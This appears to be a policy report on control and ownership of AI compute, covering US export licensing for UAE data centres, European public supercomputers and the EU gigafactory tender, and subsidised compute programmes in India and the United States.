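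G42's exemption ends in April unless G42 has become a US company by then or BIS approves it again. The rule does not define a US company, so it is unclear whether moving the headquarters would be enough or whether Americans would have to own most of the shares. Hancock reported that G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If they sell, an American licensing condition will have changed who owns the UAE's largest AI project.

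### The conditions that are public

American officials have published some of the conditions and kept others private.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips an approved company may receive and reserves no share for American operators. Earlier plans included both a limit and a reserved share. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The approved list still favours American companies, because their access does not expire in April.

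The November 2025 approvals required both Gulf companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not specify. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that supports the exports, called this a "vague mandate" and asked the department to publish the details. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether G42 has to report only where its chips are or also who uses them.

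The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres. Particle News' *OpenAI Launches First Overseas Stargate AI Campus in UAE* reports that the UAE must match every dollar spent in Abu Dhabi with a dollar in the United States. OpenAI's announcement does not mention this ratio, so the amount is uncertain.

The restrictions on Chinese companies are clearer. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for the chips. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) confirms that approved recipients still need a licence to pass chips to a Chinese-owned company. They also need one if they know the chips will train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.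 Since November 2026, the worldwide rule on data centres with large Chinese tenants has also applied to approved recipients.

### How a licence divides control

| Decision | Host state and owner | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Build and power the site | Decide for themselves | No direct say |
| Install new chips | Choose what to order | Can refuse a licence or end an approval |
| Transfer chips to another company in the UAE | Choose the buyer | Must license the transfer unless the recipient and all end users are approved |
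| Choose tenants | Choose, within the operators' contracts | Restricts Chinese tenants |
| Switch off running chips | Can cut the power | Has no switch, but can put pressure on American operators |

In property-rights terms, the US government holds part of the rights to sell and to choose tenants, even though it owns nothing on the site.

American licensing has much more power over future deliveries than over chips already installed. If G42's approval lapsed in April, its installed chips would stay in Abu Dhabi and could keep running, because the rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within the country. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* reports that BIS took a similar position in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies, telling legitimate data-centre operators that they need not stop using installed chips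 "until further notice", which is not a permanent promise.

Washington can do more if an owner breaks the rules. American export law forbids people to use or service controlled goods they know were exported illegally, and the government can blacklist the company. It could also demand that OpenAI and Oracle, as American companies, stop operating the site. This might be the quickest way for Washington to shut the site down, but it would depend on finding a suitable law, and perhaps on Emirati staff not running it without them.

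The UAE can act faster because it controls the territory and presumably the electricity, so it could shut down Stargate within hours even if the operators objected. But it could not then make Washington send replacement chips, and a cluster that gets no new chips soon falls behind, so each government can block something the other needs.

Hart and Moore's hold-up problem fits this arrangement well. G42's buildings are worth far less without American chips, and BIS published its demand that G42 become American more than a year after the project began. G42 had spent a lot of money by then, which weakened its bargaining position. The UAE has some bargaining power too, since American companies want its investment and sites. But an owner who expects the licensing terms to change every year has a reason to build in smaller steps.

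### State money, cheap power and slow licences

If the first 200 megawatts open by the end of December, they will have taken about 19 months from the announcement. That would be slightly faster than the industry benchmark of two years for a new 100-megawatt site, but much slower than the best private builders, such as SpaceX, which added a gigawatt in the year to mid-2026.

Licensing accounts for some of the wait. G42 and Humain waited six months after Trump's visit for approval to buy 35,000 chips each, and G42 waited almost eight more months for the wider exemption. The wait until November probably did not delay the buildings, which were still under construction, but it could have delayed chip orders, since Nvidia has other customers who can take delivery without a licence.

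Cheap electricity saves as little here as in western China. If power in Abu Dhabi cost two cents less per kilowatt-hour than elsewhere, the first 200 megawatts would save about $35 million a year, or 0.6% of the roughly $6 billion they cost to build. Getting enough power quickly matters more. The full 5-gigawatt campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

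Saudi Arabia seems to have the same problem. In November 2026 the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Up to $293 million is for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies took this as a sign that power connections are scarcer than chips in Saudi Arabia. Humain may instead be starting with what takes longest to build, and it needs no American licence for a substation.

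State capital has limits as well. PIF has about $900 billion but has told its companies to rely on it less. Humain is seeking $2.5 billion from outside investors for data centres and wants to list its shares by 2029, when most of its construction spending will probably still lie ahead. G42 is also looking for outside money. Both are starting to depend on investors much as Google and CoreWeave do, although their governments could presumably rescue them if those investors lost interest.

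### Data centres as targets

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site and named it a potential target.

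The damaged data centres belonged to a private American company, so the damage is no evidence that state ownership makes data centres a target for missiles. The problem was their location, and Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war.

Work on the campus continued after its builders took measures to protect the workers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية. But sources told Reuters that officials now expect to spread the rest of the project over several sites and are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and interceptors for drones and missiles. Some facilities with military data might be built inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

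A spread-out campus would survive an attack better but, like xAI's scattered sites, would suit inference better than training a single large model. The new design would also make the chips harder to monitor, because inspectors would have more places to visit and satellites can't see cooling fans inside a mountain as easily as on a roof.

### Should large clusters go there?

The Middle East Institute argues that the United States is in a "compute marathon" with China and can stay ahead only by adding capacity abroad as well as at home. Whether this is true depends on what limits American construction. If the United States runs short of power connections or money before it runs short of chips, Gulf sites add to the total capacity that American companies can use. If chips are the limit, every GB300 in Abu Dhabi is one that a data centre in Texas doesn't get. Chips have been scarce in 2026, but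 delays in getting grid power are common too, so the argument has some merit, though less than the institute suggests.

Selling chips to Gulf companies also has a diplomatic rationale. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst of Gulf technology policy, told Hancock that G42 and Humain both want to stay within the American AI ecosystem. The sales give Washington a say in their choice of tenants and partners, which it would lose if they bought from Huawei instead. For now Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, so the UAE would find it hard to switch.

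Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics of the July rule fear G42 could rent its compute to Beijing. The November rule reduces that risk but does not remove it, because a Chinese company could secretly use the chips through a local tenant, as Alibaba allegedly did in Malaysia. BIS can lower the UAE's status if the country tolerates evasion. It also has an export control officer there, but the officer would still need the owner's help to find out who is using the chips.

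Independent oversight is difficult because Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42 and also advises the UAE's president on national security. The person with most to gain from a large training run might therefore advise the state on whether to stop it. Emirati government agencies can receive chips without a licence or any published limit, so the US government has fewer chances to object.

The American veto is also not very stable. Democrats and Republicans in Congress have pushed for tighter chip controls, but the executive branch issues the licences (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). A new president could tighten the terms for future deliveries fairly quickly, but would have far less control over chips that had already arrived.

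## Publicly owned research supercomputers in Europe

Some European public bodies own AI chips outright and give most of the computing time to researchers for free. Three of their largest machines are JUPITER in Germany, Isambard-AI in Britain and Alps in Switzerland. Together they have about 40,000 H100e, roughly 0.2% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The European Union (EU) now wants "AI gigafactories" several times the size of JUPITER, but private companies would own most or all of each one.

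### Three machines with the same chip

All three machines use Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU with an H100-generation GPU. Each GH200 counts as about one H100e.

| | JUPITER | Isambard-AI | Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or operator | EuroHPC JU owns it; the Jülich research centre runs it | University of Bristol, with government money | ETH Zurich, through the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre |
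| Cost | About €500 million, including six years of operation | £225 million | About 100 million Swiss francs |
| GH200 chips | About 24,000 | 5,448 | 10,752 |
| From decision to opening | June 2022 to September 2025 | September 2023 to July 2025 | April 2021 to September 2024 |
| Use for AI | Shared with other sciences | Mainly AI | About a fifth set aside for one AI programme |

The EU and more than 30 countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). EuroHPC JU paid for half of the JUPITER supercomputer, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each.

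JUPITER provides compute very cheaply. If all its chips worked all the time for six years, each hour would cost

*€500 million ÷ (24,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 6 years) ≈ €0.40 per chip*

At half that use, the cost would still be about €0.80, while tenants were paying neoclouds $2.74 per H100-hour in October 2026. EuroHPC JU makes no profit on the machine and ordered it in 2023, before rents rose. The comparison makes JUPITER look somewhat better than it should, because its chips will be old by 2031 and the €500 million may leave out some costs. But a government that can keep a cluster busy for years has a good financial reason to buy one.

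Public owners build slowly, though. JUPITER took 39 months from the choice of site to the opening, and 16 of those passed before EuroHPC JU signed the main contract. xAI had the first cluster of Colossus 1 running in 122 days. Isambard-AI took 22 months, perhaps because it is smaller and one government paid for it. Alps took 41 months, but Nvidia was not yet making the GH200 chips it uses when the Swiss centre announced the project.

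Governments can also change their minds about building supercomputers. In 2024, Britain cancelled one that would have cost around £900 million, according to *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Ministers revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million. Companies can cancel data centres just as suddenly, but rarely because of an election.

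### How researchers get time

A researcher who wants time on one of these machines usually has to apply for it. Reviewers judge the proposal's scientific merit and whether the work needs such a large computer. A successful applicant gets a budget of chip-hours, and software then places each job in a queue. Research centres commonly stop any job after about a day, so a team training a large model has to save its progress and restart, or ask for a special reservation.

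EuroHPC JU allocates about half of JUPITER's time to users across Europe, and Germany allocates the rest through its national programmes. AI projects compete for this time with climate modelling, physics and other sciences, so AI's share changes with each round of awards. Companies can also apply, and EuroHPC JU has created quicker routes for start-ups and other firms that want to develop AI, with separate tiers for projects that need up to 5,000 chip-hours, up to 50,000, or more. At October's rental price, 50,000 chip-hours would cost about $137,000.

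Isambard-AI is the largest part of Britain's AI Research Resource, which also includes Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge. University researchers and smaller companies apply for access through UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, which runs different competitions for small and large projects.

Most scientists get time on Alps through peer review, but the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, has its own allocation of more than 20 million of the about 94 million chip-hours Alps can provide each year. The Swiss national weather service also runs its forecasts on Alps.

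Davies and Vipra report that research projects get free time on EuroHPC machines but have to publish their results. British and Swiss academic users are generally expected to report on their work and acknowledge the machine in their papers. These conditions don't normally require users to release a model's weights. Davies and Vipra also found that few public programmes anywhere ask for a share of profits or restrict commercial use. A start-up could therefore use free time on public chips to train a product and keep all the income, a risk they call "value capture".

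### The AI Security Institute's place in the queue

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, such as helping users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. When the government set up the institute in November 2023, it promised it priority on the national AI supercomputers for research into the safety of advanced models, but did not commit to a fixed number of hours.

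A national supercomputer is of little help in testing closed models, which run on chips that the lab owns or rents. The institute sends those models questions and tasks, and needs the lab's permission for any deeper access. When it can download a model's weights, it can use its own supercomputer allocation to examine the model's internal workings or retrain it to see how easily the safeguards can be removed.

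Public chips therefore make the institute's own experiments more independent, but they don't give it access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The institute also uses private chips. The Alignment Project, a grant programme it launched in 2025, offers researchers computing time on Amazon's cloud.

### Apertus, a language model from a public machine

Apertus is the best test of what a publicly owned supercomputer can produce. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre released the language model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

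The training data covered more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. The developers left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even if the pages were collected before the request. They also changed the training method to make the model less likely to memorise long passages.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the larger model needed about

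*6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

The developers' technical report puts this at about 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 of Alps's chips at once. With all 4,096 running without interruption, the work would take 61 days, but the developers thought 90 days more realistic, allowing for failures and restarts. Renting the same chip-hours at October 2026 prices would cost about $16 million.

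Meta reported using 7 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, on a similar amount of text. The Swiss team therefore seems to have used its chips about as efficiently as one of the world's richest companies. The technical report also compared the models on a set of general language tests, and the results were similar.

| Model | Released | Owner of the chips | Average score | Can outsiders reconstruct the training data? |
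|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | ETH Zurich | 67.5% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | Meta | 67.3% | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | Not disclosed | 69.8% | No |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | Google | 67.7% | Yes |

Apertus thus matched a commercial model that was already 14 months old. These tests are also fairly easy, and Apertus did worse against the same models in mathematics and programming. It was far behind the best closed models of September 2025.

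By late 2026 the gap had grown. OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could have repeated the Apertus run in about two and a half hours. A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's legal threshold, would occupy all of Alps for about nine months or all of JUPITER for about four.

Apertus is much more open than its commercial rivals. The developers released the weights, the training code, instructions for rebuilding the dataset, and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Anybody may use or change the model, including for profit. Unlike with Llama or Qwen, researchers can study how an ability appeared during training or check whether a test question was in the data.

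But developers didn't need publicly owned chips to be this open. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, trained OLMo 2 on a cluster in Google's cloud and released it just as openly. The German open model Soofi is being trained in a data centre owned by the telecom company Deutsche Telekom, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*. The openness came from the developers' aims and from funders who didn't need to sell the model. Public ownership mattered because it gave a university team millions of chip-hours that it might not have been able to rent.

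### From AI Factories to gigafactories

In 2024 the EU changed EuroHPC JU's rules to let it create AI Factories. An AI Factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI, with staff, data and training for the start-ups and researchers who use it. EUbusiness reported that the first seven would more than double EuroHPC JU's computing capacity and be deployed in 2025 and 2026. There are now 19, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). JUPITER is the most powerful machine in the network.

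The EU decided that these would not be enough. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) describes the most advanced AI Factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models and notes that EuroHPC JU lacked the legal powers to support anything much larger. The regulation, in force since 20 January 2026, gives EuroHPC JU those powers and defines a gigafactory as a site that can both develop very large models and run them for many users.

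The gigafactory plan also changes who owns the chips. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match that. The private consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. In return for the EU's money, EuroHPC JU could own a proportional share of the equipment for at least five years or buy computing time in advance.

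Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time. Under the current plan, it would own none of the chips and would instead be a long-term customer, much like those whose contracts help CoreWeave borrow. Lockwood, a critic of the plan, considers it closer to a public subsidy for private companies than to the EU's traditional public supercomputers.

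EuroHPC JU would still have some powers that an ordinary tenant lacks. Each site will have a public governance body, made up of the European Commission and the countries that pay. This body must approve any change in the site's ultimate owner or strategic purpose, and any deal with a foreign customer that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy. The regulation therefore transfers some residual control from the owner to the public side, even though the public side owns none of the chips.

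### The terms of the tender

EuroHPC JU opened the competition on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide it into two lots.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum size at first | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money at first, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
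| Further EU money, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The programme's headline figure of €30 billion combines €10 billion of public money with an expected €20 billion from companies. The EU has committed only about €1 billion so far (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), and participating countries must at least match it. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

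Some of the larger promises may never be paid in full, because of the 17% limit. To receive the maximum of €1 billion from the EU, a large gigafactory would have to spend

*€1 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion*

on computing equipment alone. EuroHPC JU expects a whole gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, so a consortium that spent only that much would get less than the maximum.

The tender requires an EU-controlled company to lead each project and EU law to govern the project's core operations. But a gigafactory may sign up American hyperscalers as major customers, and their services need not meet all the same conditions. Open Future argues that these companies' business could fill sites meant to reduce Europe's dependence on them. The risk is real because few European customers need tens of thousands of chips. The tender does require every site to screen its final users, including those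 who come through a hyperscaler.

### No winners yet

By 5 December 2026 EuroHPC JU had not selected any consortium, so nobody had begun building a gigafactory under one of its contracts. The programme was already late. The Commission had first planned to open the competition by the end of 2025, according to TelcoTitans' *EC’s AI Gigafactory timetable is already slipping*. Bids were then due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU extended the deadlines because countries in Lot 1 needed more time to approve their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

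Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported that EuroHPC JU expected to choose winners in early 2027 and to have each site operating within 18 months of signing. Most sites would then start operating in the second half of 2028, a little later than the mid-2028 target in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Lot 1 will probably start later still.

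Some likely bidders have doubts. Tim Höttges, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, said in November that his investors could not finance a gigafactory on the current terms. According to Bernhard, Höttges had expected public bodies to guarantee 30–35% of a site's use but calculated that the tender guaranteed 10–15% at most. The difference may arise because the limit on public money is based on the cost of the computing equipment and excludes the building and running costs. Höttges also complained that operators would have to keep 60% of their capacity available for public users.

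Höttges wants better terms, so his figures may be a bargaining position. But Deutsche Telekom had just announced that its existing AI data centre in Munich was sold out nine months after opening, and that it would double the number of chips there. The company seems willing to build when it can find paying customers.

The telecom company Vodafone and the web host Ionos have left a German consortium led by the builder Hochtief, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (Seyfferth, 2026). *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three smaller companies plan to bid for a gigafactory spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. One of its sites would still have to reach 75,000 H100e on its own.

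### Seven gigafactories and one private cluster

SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 550,000 Blackwell chips by June 2026, on robonomics' estimate. At the B200's rating, those equal about 1.25 million H100e.

| | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 2% |
| One large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 8% |
| All seven gigafactories at first | 220,000 | 18% |
| All seven gigafactories, full size | 600,000 | 48% |

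The gigafactory figures are minimums that bidders may exceed. If all seven opened at their minimum size in mid-2028 and the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year until then, together they would have about 0.1% of the world total. JUPITER alone had a slightly larger share at the end of 2025.

A full-size large gigafactory could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days using every chip, although its commercial customers would be very unlikely to allow that. Under the tender, operators should try to provide a single large block of chips when public bodies need one. The regulation also lets EuroHPC JU award free computing time, through a competition, to projects that build open frontier models. Europe could therefore train a much larger successor to Apertus, but it would be at least two years away.

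JUPITER was among the ten most powerful systems on the November 2026 TOP500 list, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The list ranks machines by a test of high-precision arithmetic, which matters for physics but much less for AI. Owners choose whether to enter, and most of the largest private AI clusters are not on the list.

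### Is it worth the money?

Supporters of public compute argue that it makes research more open, lets outsiders scrutinise AI and reduces dependence on a few companies. There is good evidence that it makes research more open, at least for models well behind the frontier. Apertus also helps with scrutiny, because researchers can use it to test theories about training that they cannot test on closed models, though their findings may not apply to much larger models.

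Public ownership provides only partial independence. Google or SpaceX could reclaim chips they rent out and use them to train a competing model. The Swiss AI Initiative does not face this risk with Alps, but the machine relies on Nvidia's GH200 chips, and American export rules can affect public buyers as well as private ones. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip imports by Switzerland and several EU members.

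Critics also call public compute a subsidy to American chipmakers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Much of the money will certainly go to American chipmakers. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same chips to other buyers, so European orders probably add little to its profits. European taxpayers should worry more about the lack of a good alternative. JUPITER was supposed to include a section built on a European processor, but that section was still missing when the machine opened.

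Europe's public supercomputers are small mostly because of limited budgets, since public ownership doesn't prevent a government from buying 500,000 chips. Most users may not need a larger machine, though. Davies and Vipra's interviewees reported that most researchers and start-ups want a few GPUs at short notice, with good software and support, rather than a share of a giant system. More money for machines like Isambard-AI and faster decisions on applications would probably help these users more than a gigafactory would.

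## Public access to private chips in India and the United States

A government can give researchers computing time without buying a supercomputer. India pays part of the rent on chips that private companies own, while the United States has combined federal machines with credits donated by companies. India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, offers 38,231 chips, almost as many as JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Alps combined, but only about a fifth of the chips it offered were in use in early 2026.

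### How India sets the price

India's cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years (about $1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar, roughly the early 2026 rate). That August the electronics ministry, MeitY, invited companies to offer chips through a government portal. Nineteen applied and ten qualified, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The ten included Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks.

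Each company bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest bid, called L1, became the price for that type, and other companies could supply it only if they matched L1. Some seem to have refused at first. The companies offered 18,693 chips in the first round, but according to a ministerial reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, only 14,517 were at L1 prices.

The government then pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* gives a price of ₹1,224 an hour for eight H100s in March 2026, so a user with the full subsidy pays

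*₹1,224 ÷ 8 × 0.6 ≈ ₹92 per chip-hour*

or about $1.02. Ministers often quote ₹65 instead, but Lokmat Times makes clear that this is an average over all the chips on offer, many of which are much weaker than an H100.

The bidding lowers the price more than the subsidy does. Before any subsidy, an H100 costs ₹153 ($1.70) an hour, while neoclouds were charging $2.74 in October 2026. Part of that gap exists because the companies bid before rents rose. MeitY's comparison with the market is less useful because it lists a market price of ₹480 for one H100 but about ₹1,401 per chip for a set of eight. The same winning bid of ₹170 per chip therefore counts as a 65% discount in one row and 88% in the other.

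### Sarvam's subsidy, worked through

Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, received the largest award. The government chose it in April 2025 to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* reports that Sarvam got 4,096 H100s from Yotta at a cost of ₹2,467 million, of which the government paid ₹987 million, or 40%. The rental lasted six months, according to press reports collected by veda.ng, a personal website. That works out as

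*4,096 chips × 4,380 hours ≈ 17.9 million chip-hours*

*₹2,467 million ÷ 17.9 million ≈ ₹138 per chip-hour*

The lowest bid (L1) for a six-month booking was ₹139 per chip-hour, so the reported figures are probably right. The government paid about ₹55 per chip-hour and Sarvam about ₹83, or roughly $11 million and $16 million in total. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips could have done about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about four times as many as it took to train the larger Apertus model.

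Outlook Business also quotes an unnamed person who said that developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) get a 100% subsidy. Sarvam's 40% subsidy seems to contradict this, but an equity deal may explain the difference. Sarvam gave the government debentures that should convert into a stake of 1–2%, in a funding round that valued the company at about $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. A stake that size is worth $15–30 million, a range that includes the full $27 million bill but is above the $11 million subsidy. The government may therefore have paid the whole bill and counted some of it as an investment, although it could also have received its shares at a discount.

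The early subsidies were concentrated. Outlook Business reports that the scheme had paid ₹1,119 million in subsidies by then. If that total includes Sarvam's award, Sarvam received 88% of it.

### Offered, installed and used

The Indian government counts a chip as "onboarded" once a company has agreed to supply it. By mid-2025 the official total had passed 34,000, but companies had installed only about 17,300, and two of the first ten providers had installed none (Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*).

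The best figures on use come from IndiaAI's letter to its providers, which The Economic Times reported and veda.ng relays. Of the 33,099 chips that companies had committed, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 (38%) to users, who were running 7,418 (22%). Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also puts use at a fifth, perhaps based on the same letter, and attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

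Officials mostly blame weak demand. One told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* also reports that Indian demand lags behind the supply of chips. But Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), published later in the same month as the first article, reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power.

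Chips can sit idle while companies still need them if the lease terms don't suit those companies. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), the consultant Abhijeet Kate says that a seven-day limit on leases makes longer fine-tuning runs risky. He also estimates that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for chips want them for inference. A company that serves customers every day can't easily rely on a lease that ends in a week. The limit evidently did not apply to Sarvam. Singh also interviewed Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm, who complained that many of the chips suit inference better than frontier training, so the hardware may not suit every large project either.

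The government has made two changes to help the providers. It is likely to encourage them to sell spare capacity to anyone in the world at commercial prices. Rhodium Group warned that Chinese developers might want it, though the American rule of November 2026 now limits how much an Indian data centre can supply to them. For the next 10,000 chips, the government also plans to buy five years of use in advance and hand it out as people apply. One official gave example prices of ₹57 an hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for an AMD MI300X. Over five years, 10,000 chips would cost

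*10,000 × 43,800 hours × ₹57 to ₹168 ≈ ₹25–74 billion*

or ₹5–15 billion a year before users pay their share. That is a lot for this programme. The government cut the mission's budget for 2025–26 from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion and set ₹10 billion for the following year, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The ministry's agency had received only ₹4 billion by February 2026. Long bookings should get lower prices than these, but India would still be taking on the risk of idle chips that its providers now bear.

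### Who got the time, and which models resulted

By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects. IANS (2026) reported that 78 were with government bodies, 76 with start-ups and other small companies, and 27 with academics. By August the total had reached 237, and the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for these projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 chip-hours per project, enough to run about 54 chips for a month.

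The 9.3 million hours can't cover the whole programme, because Sarvam's award alone was almost twice that. The figure probably leaves out the foundation models. MeitY publishes how many chips it has enrolled, but not how many hours each project used or how much the mission has spent on compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the 78 government projects used more computing time than the academics, or whether use has risen since the letter to providers.

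The Indian government has selected 20 proposals for foundation models. According to ANI, the results so far are Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video generator from Avataar AI. Subsidised chips helped Sarvam train a large model, but the company has also raised at least $234 million from private investors and might have rented the chips without the subsidy.

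In November 2026 Sarvam faced criticism for offering Chinese models on its commercial platform. The ministry's top civil servant found no misuse of public support, according to WebIndia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026). Amar Ujala, a Hindi newspaper, reported that Sarvam said the platform runs on privately funded chips. A subsidy for one project gives the government little say over what the company does with its other chips.

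### America's borrowed research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American attempt to pool compute for researchers. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) instead opened a small two-year pilot in January 2024, with other agencies and more than 20 companies and non-profits. A researcher submits one application, and the organisers match it to a machine or a donor.

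The pilot mostly uses computing resources that others already own. Federal agencies and universities give time on their supercomputers. Nvidia promised $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits. The pilot had supported more than 400 research projects by the summer of 2025. Spread evenly, the two companies' $50 million would come to $125,000 a project, or about 46,000 H100-hours at October 2026 prices. That is close to India's average, though donors tend to value their gifts at list prices, at which the same money buys fewer hours.

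Researchers asked for more computing time than the pilot could provide. Its public project list includes only successful applications, so it doesn't show how much research the shortage prevented. The supply also changes when a contributor leaves. Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer and one of the pilot's first machines, shut down in November 2024.

NSF planned to turn the pilot into a permanent service in 2026. In September 2025 it offered up to $35 million over five years for an organisation to run an operations centre. Even if all of that money went on H100s at $35,000 each, it would buy only 1,000, so the permanent service would still rely on chips owned by others.

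California has a similar plan but is at an earlier stage. Its 2025 law on frontier AI set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027.

### The Genesis Mission's shared machines

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform for research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. A month later the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Nvidia, AMD, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

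The department had already announced several new machines with chipmakers. AMD is supplying Lux, which was due at Oak Ridge in early 2026. Nvidia and Oracle are working with Argonne National Laboratory on Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. If its chips are rated as B200s, Solstice would have about 227,000 H100e, more than nine times as much as JUPITER and slightly more than all seven European gigafactories combined at their minimum starting size.

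An official told Reuters that under the AMD deal, the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. This suggests that the companies own the chips, at least at first, although the shared investment makes this less clear. Nvidia and Oracle's partnership with Argonne also relies on private investment, but exactly how the partners divide ownership and computing time isn't public.

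National laboratory scientists are the main intended users. The president's order also allows access for universities and companies under agreements covering security and intellectual property. A start-up can't rent chips by the hour on demand, as it can from a neocloud. Genesis gives the government a large cluster quickly, but the public share of Solstice might be much smaller than 100,000 chips.

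### Renting access or owning the machine

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | What the public side provides | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI | Indian cloud companies | Up to 40% of the price, sometimes more | Start-ups, government bodies, academics |
| NAIRR pilot | Public bodies and companies | Time on public machines | Academics and students |
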